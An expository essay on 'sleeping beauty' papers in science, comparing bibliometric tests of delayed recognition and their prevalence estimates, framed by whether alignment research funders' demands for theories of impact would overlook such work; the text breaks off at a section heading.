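# Delayed recognition in science: sleeping-beauty papers and whether alignment funders could spot them

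## What delayed recognition means and why it matters to research funders

A scientific paper has delayed recognition when hardly anyone cites it for years after publication and then many people do. Bibliometricians, who study science through its publication records, call a paper that shows this pattern strongly a sleeping beauty. An extreme example is "Massive N = 2a supergravity in ten dimensions", which the physicist Larry Romans published in *Physics Letters B* in 1986. It had no citations in its first ten years, excluding any by Romans himself, and 64 in the next four. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, found it in a database of about 20 million articles, and no other paper there combined such a long and complete sleep with such a strong revival.

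Much of the field's vocabulary comes from van Raan's short article. The ten empty years are the sleeping period, and the awakening is when yearly citations begin to climb steeply. The prince is the later paper that draws attention to the sleeping one by citing it. In this case, it is a 1995 paper by the string theorist Joseph Polchinski, who had rediscovered the phenomenon that Romans described.

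### The ordinary citation curve

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to an earlier work. Databases such as Web of Science collect these entries, so anyone with access can count how many citations a paper received each year. It is less clear what the count measures. *Attention decay in science* (Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a measure of attention, which is a modest reading and probably the safest one.

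One study traced the yearly citations of English-language articles and reviews published up to 2010, mostly using the top tenth by total citations. In most fields, yearly citations rise after publication, peak within two to seven years and then fall. The study described the fall with the curve c(t) = βe^(−αt) + γ, where c(t) is a year's citations as a share of the paper's best year, α sets the speed of the decline, β sets its size, and γ is the low level at which citations finally settle. For most papers, this exponential curve fitted better than a power law, the main alternative. Citations take more than twenty years on average to settle.

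Citations to biology papers peak sooner than citations to papers in physics, chemistry or medicine. *Bibliometric benchmarking across astronomy journals* (2025) reports that astronomy papers from 1961 peaked at about five years and were still cited at roughly half their peak rate at year twenty. Parolo and colleagues found that recent papers peak earlier and fade faster. Most of the change in fading disappears when a paper's age is measured by the number of papers published since rather than in years, so it mostly reflects growth in the number of papers.

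Because citations to most papers peak early, evaluators usually count them only over a citation window, a fixed number of years after publication. Field-Weighted Citation Impact, a widely used metric that compares a paper with others of the same field, year and type, counts citations from the publication year and the next three calendar years. *Beyond Citations* (2026), a comparison of business journals, gives at least five years as the standard convention. Romans's paper scores zero over a five-year window. Five years may also be too short for some whole fields. In economics, *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) reports that papers wait an average of 2.1 years for their first citation and, if they get that far, 8.5 years for their thirtieth. It concludes that three years is too short for the great majority of publications and that ten seems to be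 enough. But someone who has to decide on a grant or a job now can't wait ten years.

### From Mendel to the sleeping beauty

Scientists told stories about neglected discoveries long before anyone measured the pattern. The favourite was about Gregor Mendel, whose pea-breeding experiments of 1865 went unnoticed, "with some exceptions", until three botanists claimed in 1900 to have rediscovered his law (Müller-Wille, 2018). In a two-page note in 1970, Eugene Garfield, who founded the first large citation database, the Science Citation Index, asked whether scientists would have ignored Mendel if they had had such an index. Garfield also doubted the story. In a later mailing-list message, he recalled having pointed out "the mythology about Mendel's work" and credited the detective work to Conway Zirkle (Garfield, 2005).

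Two years after that note, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent proposed calling a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. Because this test doesn't depend on a discovery's impact, prematurity can explain a lack of impact without circularity. His main case was Oswald Avery's 1944 demonstration that DNA is the hereditary material. Geneticists knew of the result, but most thought DNA was the same four units repeating in the same order, and could not see how such a molecule might carry information. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave Avery more than a passing reference.

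A claim can be premature by Stent's test whether or not it is true. He applied the test to a claim of his own day, that extracts from a trained animal could transfer a memory to an untrained one. Few neurophysiologists had bothered to check the experiments, which were hard to repeat, and Stent considered the claim premature even though he allowed that the results might be untrue. He also thought that scientists were right to ignore such claims, since they would otherwise be overwhelmed by false leads. Hook took this position as the starting point for *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a volume of responses.

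Garfield returned to the subject in 1980 in the essay "Premature discovery or delayed recognition—why?". According to Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, he first used the term delayed recognition there. A decade later, in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2*, Garfield (1990) defined it as "significant research that is initially underappreciated" but wins wide regard years later. This definition assumes the research was significant from the start. Later bibliometric definitions mostly drop that assumption and use only the timing of citations. They are easier to apply, but they don't establish whether a paper deserved more attention while it was overlooked.

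By 2004 delayed recognition had become part of a dispute over how to evaluate research. Van Raan wrote that scientists under assessment had told him and his colleagues on quite a few occasions that certain papers of theirs would go unnoticed for a while because the work was ahead of its time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome". Evaluators need some answer to that claim, and he looked for sleeping beauties to find one. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) answered more bluntly that delayed recognition is rare and that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Garfield had an obvious interest in that answer because he had built the index on which citation analysis depended, but he and Glänzel supported it with a count of papers.

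Van Raan's term for delayed recognition, "sleeping beauty", is the one that caught on. His article drew 14 citations in its second year, while Garfield's 1980 essay had drawn only ten from other authors in a quarter of a century. The essay began to attract more only after van Raan's article appeared, so Mir and Ausloos class it as a sleeping beauty too. They credit van Raan's vivid wording for much of the difference in citations. The term is now used well outside the field. Open Culture reported that the musician David Byrne took the title of his 2026 book on dormant ideas from it.

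### Four things that resemble delayed recognition

Some papers never gain recognition. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found that 34% of Web of Science papers from 1980 still had no citations after ten years, excluding self-citations. For papers from 2010, the figure was 11%. They warn against treating such papers as useless, since a paper can inspire a reader who never cites it or who drops the reference to save space. In year five, though, the citation record of a paper that will never gain recognition looks just like that of a sleeping beauty. An evaluator who sees an empty record has to rely on the odds, and Glänzel and Garfield call the chance that a paper uncited for three to five years will ever be cited "quite low".

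Classics also collect many citations late in life, but they had no early period of neglect, so Van Raan designed his search to leave them out. A high average citation age is often a sign of ordinary success. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* reports that citations in the *Physical Review* journals arrive on average 6.2 years after publication, but the average is 11.7 years for papers with more than 100 citations and 18.9 years for the eleven papers with more than 1,000. A model in *Loss of sustainability in scientific work* (2022) could explain this. In the model, a paper's chance of a new citation grows in proportion to the citations it already has and shrinks with its age, so a few papers that attract a great deal of attention early can go on attracting it for decades. Both factors work against a paper with no citations at age ten, which is partly why a case like Romans's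 is so odd.

The opposite of delayed recognition is brief early fame. Costas, van Leeuwen and van Raan (2009), in *Is scientific literature subject to a 'sell-by-date'?*, call papers with this pattern flashes in the pan. They sorted 8.3 million papers, each with at least five citations, by how quickly each had gathered half of its total compared with others in its field and year. About 10% were flashes in the pan, 20% were delayed and 70% were normal. The 20% figure largely reflects the method, which draws the line for "delayed" at the slowest quarter of each field, so it includes papers only somewhat slower than their neighbours. It is therefore not an estimate of how many papers are sleeping beauties, which Costas and colleagues describe as rare and rather extreme. The classification shows that judging papers over a short citation window overrates flashes in the pan as well as underrating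 slow papers.

Scientists noticed other discoveries but resisted them. Stent's example is Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, published between 1914 and 1916. The leading authorities knew the theory and thought it ridiculous. Polanyi believed that continuing to defend it would have ended his career if he had not had more palatable work to publish, and other scientists rediscovered the theory only in the 1950s. Resistance can cause delayed recognition, which is a pattern in citation counts, but either can occur without the other. Critics can cite a paper to attack it, and referees can resist a paper before it is published, which leaves no mark on its later citation curve. Campanario used scientists' own recollections to show that journals had at first rejected some of the most cited papers in the history of science.

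One journal rejected Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts, and Ahlquist said he got it into another through a friendship. The paper averaged 8 citations a year until 1958 and reached 134 in 1967. Garfield listed it as a possible case of delayed recognition, but it would fail van Raan's test, which allows at most two citations a year during the sleeping period. A claim about sleeping beauties is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

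### Impact scrutiny in alignment research

Disputes about the Mendel syndrome usually concern how published work was assessed. Funders have a harder task because they must choose before the work exists. Funders of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the ends that their developers and users intend, make these choices under time pressure. They often ask applicants for a theory of impact (some say "theory of change"), meaning a stated chain of steps by which the research is expected to do good. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, set up a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria, which include originality and being "actionable", with tangible outputs and "pathways for impact". The fund received more than 800 applications. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects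 to advance AI alignment research*, its staff helped 101 shortlisted applicants sharpen their theory of change, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty won funding, in fields that include mathematics and economics.

Other funders narrow their choices differently. The non-profit Foresight Institute gives priority to projects that could have a significant impact before artificial general intelligence arrives, on the assumption that it will arrive soon. Research that goes unnoticed for ten years would do badly by that standard, whatever its merits. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published a list of 21 research areas for AI safety grants and said that the list leans toward areas its own evaluators know.

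Impact scrutiny here covers three practices. An evaluator can count a paper's citations some years after publication. A funder or journal can ask other researchers in the field to judge how promising the work is (peer review). A funder can also require a theory of impact in advance and reject applicants without a convincing one. Citation histories bear most directly on the first practice, because we can work out how Romans's paper would have scored on a five-year count, but we don't know what a panel would have said about it in 1985 or what theory of impact Romans might have written.

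The argument against impact scrutiny in alignment research starts from sleeping beauties, valuable papers that went almost uncited for years. On this view, nobody could have made a persuasive case for their impact during those years, so funders and reviewers who insist on such a case will systematically miss valuable work.

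## How delayed recognition is measured

How strong that argument is depends partly on how many sleeping beauties there are, and the count depends on the test. Some tests set thresholds, requiring a paper to have very few citations for some years and then many. Others give every paper a score. The tests are easier to compare using an invented paper that receives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 12, 20 and 15 citations in successive years, starting with its year of publication (year 0).

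### Thresholds for sleep and awakening

Van Raan's 2004 article measures delayed recognition with three variables. Length of sleep is the number of years a paper sleeps, counting the publication year, and he tried every length from five to ten years. Depth of sleep is the average number of citations per year over that period. A deep sleep averages at most one, and a less deep sleep averages between one and two. Awakening intensity is the number of citations in the four years right after the sleep, and the lowest class he counted was 21 to 30. He excluded self-citations throughout.

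Whether the example paper passes depends on the length of sleep the searcher chooses. At eight years it passes easily, with six citations in years 0 to 7, or 0.75 a year, which counts as deep sleep, and 52 in the next four years. At five years it fails because the following four years bring only 10 citations. At ten years it fails because the sleeping period includes part of the awakening and has 23 citations, over the limit of 20. Any length from six to nine years works, though at nine the sleep counts as less deep rather than deep.

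The number of sleeping beauties is very sensitive to these settings. Van Raan summed up his counts in what he called the Grand Sleeping Beauty Equation:

N ~ s^(−2.7) × c_s^(2.5) × c_w^(−6.6)

Here N is the number of sleeping beauties, s the length of sleep, c_s the citation rate during sleep and c_w the awakening intensity. Doubling the length of sleep cuts the number to less than a sixth, while doubling the citation rate during sleep raises it almost sixfold. Doubling the awakening intensity divides it by about 97, and van Raan called this the steepest slope ever found in bibliometric analysis. A modest change to the awakening threshold can therefore make sleeping beauties appear fairly common or extremely rare.

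A later version of his search, described in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), adds the length of the awakening as a fourth variable. It allows at most one citation a year during sleep and requires at least five a year over the next five years. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020), in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, call this approach intuitive and flexible but point out that it doesn't consider how high the citations eventually climb. A paper that slept for ten years and then drew five citations a year would qualify, even though it might not be very interesting.

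Glänzel and Garfield used a different test to argue that delayed recognition is rare. A paper had to be rarely cited in its first five years. Over the next 15, it had to collect at least 50 citations or ten times its journal's 20-year cumulative impact factor (roughly, the number of citations an average paper in the journal collects in 20 years). The example paper passes because it has one citation in its first five years and 57 in the next seven.

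Their two-page article was a popular summary of a longer study, and the two don't quite match. *Better Late Than Never* (Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, 2003) required 50 citations *and* ten times the journal's impact. Papers published in the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* in 1980 averaged about 64 citations over 21 years, so a paper there needed about 637. With "or", 50 would be enough, which is fewer than the journal's average paper received. The team had added journal impact because several papers with about 100 citations had turned out to be typical of their journals.

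The sleeping periods differ too. The longer study tried two conditions: at most one citation in the first three years, or at most two in the first five. Glänzel and Garfield's 60 delayed papers come from the three-year condition, although their article describes a five-year one. Only 16 papers met the five-year condition. One of the 60, a German medical paper, had 19 citations by the end of its fifth year, too many to count as neglected. The mistake weakens Glänzel and Garfield's case, since the condition they described would have made delayed recognition look even rarer.

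### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted a measure that did not rest on thresholds like these. Their beauty coefficient, B, compares a paper's citation history with a straight line that runs from its citations in the publication year to its citations in its best year. If c(t) is the number of citations in year t, and the peak comes in year m, the line is

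ℓ(t) = c(0) + t × [c(m) − c(0)] / m

and the coefficient is

B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)), summed from t = 0 to t = m.

Each year contributes the gap between the line and the actual citation count, divided by that count (or by 1 if the count is zero). Dividing gives less weight to years in which the paper was already well cited. The example paper peaks at 20 citations in year 10, so its line rises by two citations a year.

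| Year | Citations | Line | Gap | Contribution to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 41.7. Ke and colleagues computed B for 22 million Web of Science papers with at least one citation. The cutoff for the top 1% was 33.21, so the example paper would be in that group.

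They define the awakening time as the year, up to the peak, in which the citation curve lies farthest from the line. They measure this distance at right angles to the line, but the year with the largest vertical gap is always the same year. Here it is year 7, the last quiet year before citations pick up.

A paper whose citations rise by the same amount every year has B = 0, because it never leaves the line. If it received 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 citations a year, it would have 110 by year 10, compared with 43 for the example paper, but none of them would count as delayed. B is also zero, by definition, if citations peak in the publication year. It is negative for papers whose citations rise fast and then level off, which made up about 7% of the Web of Science papers. A 1906 chemistry paper by Herbert Freundlich on adsorption scored 11,600. Because the scores are so skewed, *Opening Knowledge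 Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), which uses B to measure delayed recognition, shifts them all upward to remove negative values and then takes logarithms.

A paper can have a high B with few citations. For a paper with no citations before its peak, the formula reduces to c(m) × (m − 1) / 2. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 19 and a peak of four in year 20 therefore scores 38, which is enough for the top 1%. Researchers looking for papers that eventually became heavily cited also need to set a minimum number of citations.

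Because of the division by c(t), a paper whose citations came later doesn't always have a higher B than one with the same total, although Ke and colleagues say it does. If the example paper's two citations in year 7 had come a year earlier, B would have risen from 41.7 to 46.7, because the empty year 7 would contribute 14 instead of 6, while year 6's contribution would drop only from 5 to 2. Small differences in B between papers therefore don't mean much.

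B still leaves some arbitrary choices. Ke and colleagues found a continuous spread of scores with no natural break between sleeping beauties and other papers, so counting sleeping beauties requires choosing a cutoff. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength, since researchers can fit the cutoff to their purpose. But a cutoff at the top 1% can't show how common sleeping beauties are, because it labels 1% of papers as sleeping beauties whatever their scores.

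### Hard cases

As the scientific literature grows, an old paper has more chances to be cited. Van Raan's database included 656,991 publications from 1980 and 1,046,839 from 2000. He adjusted his counts for this growth, but B uses raw citations. The effect on B is slight over a decade or two, but at the growth rate of those twenty years, the literature would expand about tenfold in a century. A paper that kept the same share of all citations for that long might go from 5 citations a year to 50, which would give it a B of about 53 and put it in the top 1% even though it had never slept. Few papers hold their share for a century, and growth on this scale can't explain scores in the thousands. It does raise the scores of very old papers, though, and the fifteen papers with the highest B in Ke and colleagues' data all date from before 1959.

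B also ignores everything after the peak. If the example paper had received no citations in year 11 instead of 15, its score would be the same, so B can't distinguish a lasting revival from a brief one. But a new peak can change both the score and the awakening year. If the example paper went on to receive 60 citations in year 12, its B would jump from 41.7 to about 117 and its awakening would move from year 7 to year 11. The problem is milder for Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition, which peaked at 19 citations in both 2018 and 2023. Mir and Ausloos had to report two values of B, but both put the awakening in 2006. Most scores are probably settled. Ke and colleagues found that, among papers with a positive B, annual citations had already fallen to half their peak or less for about 90% of those in the American Physical Society's journals and 86% of those in Web of Science.

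Differences between fields affect every test that uses raw counts. Glänzel and colleagues looked at papers from 1980 that had been cited by 2000. Only 60% of those in mathematics had their first citation within three years, compared with more than 80% in biomedical research. About a third of all the 1980 mathematics papers had no citations. An ordinary mathematics paper can therefore meet a sleep threshold, but it may then be unlikely to reach 50 citations. B has a related weakness, because it increases with the height of the peak, and peaks are higher in fields with more citations. Ke and colleagues accept that comparing scores across fields or ages may be problematic.

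Recent papers can't yet qualify under most of these tests, because a six-year-old paper can't have slept for ten years. B has no minimum age, but a young paper needs many more citations to score well. A paper with no earlier citations needs 17 citations in year 5 to reach 33.21, compared with four in year 20. *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022) reports that B tends to be small for recent papers for this reason. A low count of sleeping beauties from the last ten or fifteen years is therefore not evidence that science has become quicker to recognise good work.

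Some papers seem neglected only because the database searched misses most of their citations. One of the fifteen delayed papers that Glänzel and colleagues examined closely was a *Psychological Bulletin* article on how to judge the fit of statistical models. In the Science Citation Index, it had one citation in its first three years and 239 by 2000. In the Social Sciences Citation Index, which they had not used for the search, it had more than 2,000 and had been popular since 1981. Computer searches can also easily miss citations that contain errors. Of 138 citations to a paper Glänzel co-wrote, 25 had a mistake such as a wrong page or year. An error rate of 18% is tolerable in a study of whole countries, but less so in a test that depends on whether a paper had two citations or three.

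### What later measures repair

Several newer measures each address some of these problems. Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, proposed the citation angle. This is the angle β between the time axis and a line drawn from the start of a paper's citation history to a peak, so tan β is the number of citations at the peak divided by the years taken to reach it. Each paper can have an early angle, for a peak in the first half of its history, and a late angle, for a peak in the second half. A paper counts as a typical sleeping beauty if its late angle is above 5°, it has more than 20 citations in the four years around the late peak, it averaged at most two citations a year while asleep, and its early and late peaks are at least ten years apart. An early angle above 60°, with similar additional conditions, indicates a flash in the pan, which they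 call a "smart girl".

The angle can pick up a paper with two bursts of attention, which B often misses because it is based only on the highest peak. Among 166,870 natural science articles from 1980, Ye and Bornmann found five that met both sets of conditions, including two about Saturn's magnetosphere. The B scores of the five ranged from −0.3 to 7.8. Such papers may not belong in a study of delayed recognition, since scientists had not overlooked them to begin with. Ye and Bornmann also acknowledge that the angle distinguishes poorly between strong peaks. Ten citations per year of waiting gives 84° and twenty gives 87°.

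Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, accounted for differences between fields by dividing each paper's citations in a given year by that year's average for cited papers in the same field. This also helps adjust for the growth of the literature, because the average rises as the literature grows. Over a 16-year window, a paper counted as delayed if its score peaked above 1.6 after year 13 and stayed below 0.4 in the years before the peak, excluding the two years just before it. They found 315 such papers among about 5.4 million. The example paper would fail in any field because it peaks in year 10. Normalising the counts makes fields comparable, but the test still relies on strict thresholds.

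In *Distinguishing sleeping beauties in science* (2016), Li and Ye set out four rules for a good measure. It should penalise early citations, use the whole citation history, give an awakening time that does not change over time, and avoid arbitrary thresholds for sleep and awakening. None of the measures described here follows all four. B avoids the thresholds and usually penalises early citations, but it ignores the years after the peak and its awakening time can change. The other tests all depend on thresholds. In *Revisiting Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2023), Yadav, Scholz and Pervin proposed another coefficient because they found that existing methods either rely on arbitrary thresholds or give inconsistent values.

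All these measures assess one paper at a time, so they can miss an idea that consists of combining two papers. Zhao and colleagues looked for pairs of papers that hardly anyone cited together for at least ten years before many authors began to do so. They found 1,196 such pairs, made up of 1,267 different papers. Only 128 of those papers were individually sleeping beauties by a version of van Raan's test.

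### How far the methods disagree

Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, ran three methods on the same 178,383 computer science papers, all with at least 20 citations. Their own method smooths a paper's yearly citations, divides them by the highest value, and requires the result to stay below 0.20 for the first ten years. They found 5,086 sleeping beauties this way. They found 38,570 with a method from Li and colleagues (2014), who had studied citation patterns during the sleeping period, and 169,209 with a method from Sun and colleagues (2016), who describe the shape of a citation history with a set of numbers they call an obsolescence vector.

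Dey and colleagues attribute the difference to their stricter criteria, but that can't be the whole explanation. If their test were a stricter version of Li's, nearly all the papers it picked would be on Li's longer list, but 4,621 of the 5,086 (91%) are missing from it. The two lists share 465 papers, while two lists of the same sizes drawn at random from the dataset would share about 1,100, so the two methods seem to pick out different things. Sun's list includes 4,671 of the 5,086, but it covers 95% of the dataset, and a random list of the same length would include about 4,820. Because nearly every paper passes Sun's test, it doesn't detect delayed recognition, at least as Dey and colleagues implemented it.

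Dey and colleagues' own test can also allow more early citations than van Raan's, because it compares a paper with its own peak, which is high for a paper that eventually becomes very popular. They checked that none of their sleeping beauties had more than 50 citations in its first ten years, whereas van Raan's limit for a ten-year sleep is 20. In other cases their test is harder to pass. The example paper fails it, even after smoothing, because its 5 citations in year 8 and 12 in year 9 are both more than a fifth of its peak of 20.

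The methods agree much better about extreme cases. In his study of 110 years of *Physical Review* papers, Redner identified 12 "revived classics" using his own thresholds: publication before 1961, more than 250 citations, and an average citation age of more than 70% of the paper's age. When Ke and colleagues later ranked papers from the American Physical Society's journals by B, six of the 12 were in the top ten, and the other six also had very high scores.

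## How common it is, and in which fields

Glänzel and Garfield argued that delayed recognition is rare, based on 60 cases among about 450,000 papers from 1980, or 1.3 per 10,000. Glänzel and colleagues had earlier used a test that required at least 100 citations by 2000 but did not include journal impact. Under that test, 77 papers passed with a three-year sleep and 29 with a five-year sleep. After they added journal impact, only 16 passed with a five-year sleep. Across these tests, the rate for 1980 papers ranges from 0.4 to 1.7 per 10,000.

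In his 2004 article, van Raan searched about a million papers from 1988 for papers that had slept for ten years. He found 48, or about 0.5 per 10,000, that averaged at most one citation a year while asleep and then drew more than 20 in the next four years. Seven of these drew more than 30. Including papers that averaged between one and two citations a year while asleep adds 311 more. He thought a search for milder cases would find 100 to 1,000 a year.

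Some sources still use a round figure of 0.01%, or one paper in 10,000. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, a popular account in Works in Progress, gives it as the rate van Raan found in 2004, and *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) also uses it. The figure is at the bottom of van Raan's range for milder cases and close to Glänzel and Garfield's rate, so it is a fair order-of-magnitude estimate for papers that are little cited for years and then heavily cited. By other criteria, it can be off by a factor of ten or more.

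### What each count is a share of

Some researchers count sleeping beauties as a share of all papers, and others as a share of papers with few or no early citations. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, took the second approach. Of about 3.5 million physics papers from 1980 to 2007, 989,205 had no citations in their first five years, excluding self-citations. Only 52 of those averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. That is one in 19,000 of the uncited papers, or one in 67,000 of all physics papers.

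Those 52 come from the strictest definition of sleep he tried. When he allowed an average of up to one citation a year, 2.4 million papers counted as asleep, more than two-thirds of physics, and 3,994 of them woke. Subtracting the uncited papers from both totals leaves those with one to five citations in their first five years. About one in 360 of these woke, compared with one in 19,000 of those with none. So a paper with no early citations is much less likely to wake than one with two or three, although a busy evaluator might treat them the same.

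Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of 'Sleeping Beauty' publications in medical research*, applied a similar test to medicine. They found 5,247 papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged at most one citation a year for five years and then at least five a year for the next five. Another 4,281,407 papers were cited as rarely in their first five years but did not average five citations a year in the next five. A paper with so few early citations therefore had about a one in 800 chance of waking, which van Raan and Winnink round to one in a thousand. Their yearly totals for medicine add up to 6.8 million papers, so about 0.08% of all medical papers met the test. Including sleeps of every length from six to 20 years roughly doubles the number of cases, to around 10,000.

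The highest percentage comes from computer science, where Dey and colleagues found 5,086 sleeping beauties among the 178,383 papers they searched, or 2.85%. But those 178,383 papers all had at least 20 citations and came from a collection of more than two million. The sleeping beauties make up at most 0.25% of the whole collection.

The largest study doesn't establish what percentage of papers are sleeping beauties, because the beauty coefficient B has no natural cutoff. Of the 22 million papers that Ke and colleagues scored, about 224,000 are in the top 1%, with a B of 33 or more, and only 1,000 have a B of 318 or more. Raising the cutoff almost tenfold therefore reduces the number of sleeping beauties by a factor of about 224.

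Ke and colleagues nonetheless concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional", meaning that extreme cases are the far end of a continuous range and not a separate kind of paper. This mostly doesn't contradict Glänzel and Garfield, because it can be true however few extreme cases there are. Ke and colleagues also showed that chance doesn't easily produce such cases. They randomly reshuffled citations in the American Physical Society's journals, keeping each paper's total and allowing no paper to be cited before it existed. The highest B in the reshuffled data was 30, while in the real data a 1951 paper by the physicist Clarence Zener scored 1,722. A model in which papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have also failed to reproduce the long tail of high scores.

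### How the numbers fall as the sleep gets longer

In van Raan's 2004 equation, the number of sleeping beauties across all fields is proportional to s^(−2.7), where s is the length of sleep, so doubling the sleep divides the number by about 6.5. For recent medical papers, van Raan and Winnink put the exponent at −3.0, so doubling the sleep divides the number by eight. These exponents agree well, considering that the two studies used different awakening thresholds. The other two exponents for medicine, given in the preprint of van Raan and Winnink's study, are also fairly close to those for all fields: 1.8 against 2.5 for citations during sleep, and −6.1 against −6.6 for the strength of the awakening.

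The counts behind the medical exponent show where the law works and where it doesn't. These are the numbers of medical sleeping beauties in three groups of publication years, with the same citation thresholds throughout:

| Published | 5-year sleep | 10-year sleep | 15-year sleep | 20-year sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980–1984 | 291 | 75 | 49 | 26 |
| 1988–1992 | 970 | 100 | 57 | 56 |
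| 1998–2002 | 1,568 | 194 | too recent | too recent |

For papers from 1998 to 2002, five-year sleeps outnumber ten-year sleeps by a factor of 8.1, about what an exponent of 3 implies. For papers from the early 1980s, the factor is only 3.9. The law seems to have become steeper because five-year sleeps increased faster than ten-year sleeps. Van Raan and Winnink think it is probably because long sleeps have become less common, but their own counts don't support this very well. The number of ten-year sleeps rose from 75 to 194, or from about 0.9 to 1.3 per 10,000 medical papers.

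The power law also fails for long sleeps. Among papers from 1988 to 1992, the count drops from 970 at five years to 100 at ten, but only to 56 at 20. If each doubling of the sleep divided the count by eight, about 12 papers would have slept for 20 years. Van Raan and Winnink fitted their exponents only to sleeps of up to 15 years, so they had no reason to notice this. Part of the explanation may be that the test gets easier, since a paper is allowed 20 citations during a 20-year sleep but only five during a five-year sleep, and by the time it wakes there are many more papers to cite it. The numbers are also small. Still, a paper's chances of waking are already very low after its first decade and don't seem to get much lower.

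### The rise in medicine and where it ended

In medicine, sleeping beauties became more common during the 1980s and 1990s, though better search tools and online access might have been expected to make them rarer. Van Raan and Winnink report that the share of papers with a five-year sleep doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, growing by about 4% a year, and that the rise ended around 1998. By 2007 the share had fallen back to about its level of twenty years earlier.

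Dividing their five-year counts by the number of medical papers shows a more uneven trend. The rate per 10,000 papers was 3.6 for 1980 to 1984, 9.1 for 1988 to 1992, 6.6 for 1992 to 1996, 11.4 for 1999 to 2003 and 8.0 for 2003 to 2007. On these figures, the peak appears to come a few years after 1998, and it follows an earlier peak and a dip, so it may not mark a turning point. Cutting off the citation histories too early did not cause the late fall, because even the papers from 2007 had the full ten years that the test requires.

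Van Raan and Winnink conjecture that wider access to publications stopped the rise, but this can't be tested from the counts alone. The physics figures in van Raan's 2015 study don't help, because they stop with papers from 1994. He counted about 15 to 20 ten-year sleepers a year in physics in the early 1980s and 30 to 45 a year in the early 1990s. Correcting for the growth of the literature did not change the general picture, but he describes the statistical significance of the trend as low.

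### Quiet papers that wake, and hits that began as quiet papers

The chance that a quiet paper will become a hit can be very different from the share of hits that began as quiet papers, and people easily confuse the two. Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 papers are quiet for five years and that one of these later becomes a hit. The chance for a quiet paper is one in 700. The share of hits that began as quiet papers is 1% if there are 100 hits in all, but 50% if there are only two.

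Glänzel and colleagues write that less than a quarter of the papers with no citations in their first three years received any in the next 18, but by their own figures almost half did. Of the papers published in 1980, 40% were still uncited at the end of the third year and 21.5% remained so until 2000, which means 18.5% waited more than three years for a first citation. The "less than a quarter" is the share of *eventually cited* papers that waited that long. The same calculation gives about 30% for papers with no citations after five years, so Glänzel and Garfield understate such papers' chance of ever being cited when they call it "quite low".

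The evidence is stronger on how rarely neglected papers become highly cited. Only 0.3% of the papers with no citations in their first five years had more than 15 by 2000, compared with 25% of all papers. In medicine, the figure was the one in 800 already given, based on a looser definition of sleep and a stricter definition of awakening. Van Raan told the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed articles will remain unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". That may well be true of most of them, but the odds of waking don't show it, because a good paper that nobody rediscovers has the same citation record as a dull one.

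Sleeping beauties made up about 0.7% of the most cited tenth of medical papers from 2000. Of the 289,966 medical papers published that year, 343 were sleeping beauties with a five-year sleep. By September 2018, 57% of those 343, or about 196, were in the most cited tenth, which contains about 29,000 papers.

Van Raan and Winnink instead use the 57% to show that sleeping beauties generally become highly cited. They do, but much of this follows from the test, which requires at least 25 citations in the five years after a paper's sleep. The 0.7% excludes papers that slept for six or more years. If those doubled the number of cases, as they do in the whole medical dataset, the share would still be below 2%. It would probably be even lower, because longer sleepers had less time to catch up. Of the 43 papers from 2000 with a ten-year sleep, only about five (12%) had reached the top tenth by 2018.

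Delayed recognition was similarly rare among the papers from 1980 across the sciences as a whole. About 31% had no citations in their first five years, and 0.3% of those, or roughly 0.09% of all the papers, later passed 15 citations. Since 25% of all the papers passed 15 citations, only about 0.4% of the papers that did so had been uncited for their first five years.

Both calculations define a hit quite broadly, and a top tenth contains many papers that are merely well cited. The medical sleeping beauties amount to about 0.1% of the papers from 2000, so they could make up at most about 1% of a top tenth. They could in principle make up most of a top thousandth, though there is no evidence in these counts that they do. Van Raan and Winnink do describe at least one that became one of the most cited medical papers ever. Anyone who thinks that nearly all the value of research lies in a handful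 of papers would need a separate calculation for those papers, because the 57% figure doesn't isolate them.

### Why a physics study finds delay in a third of high-impact papers

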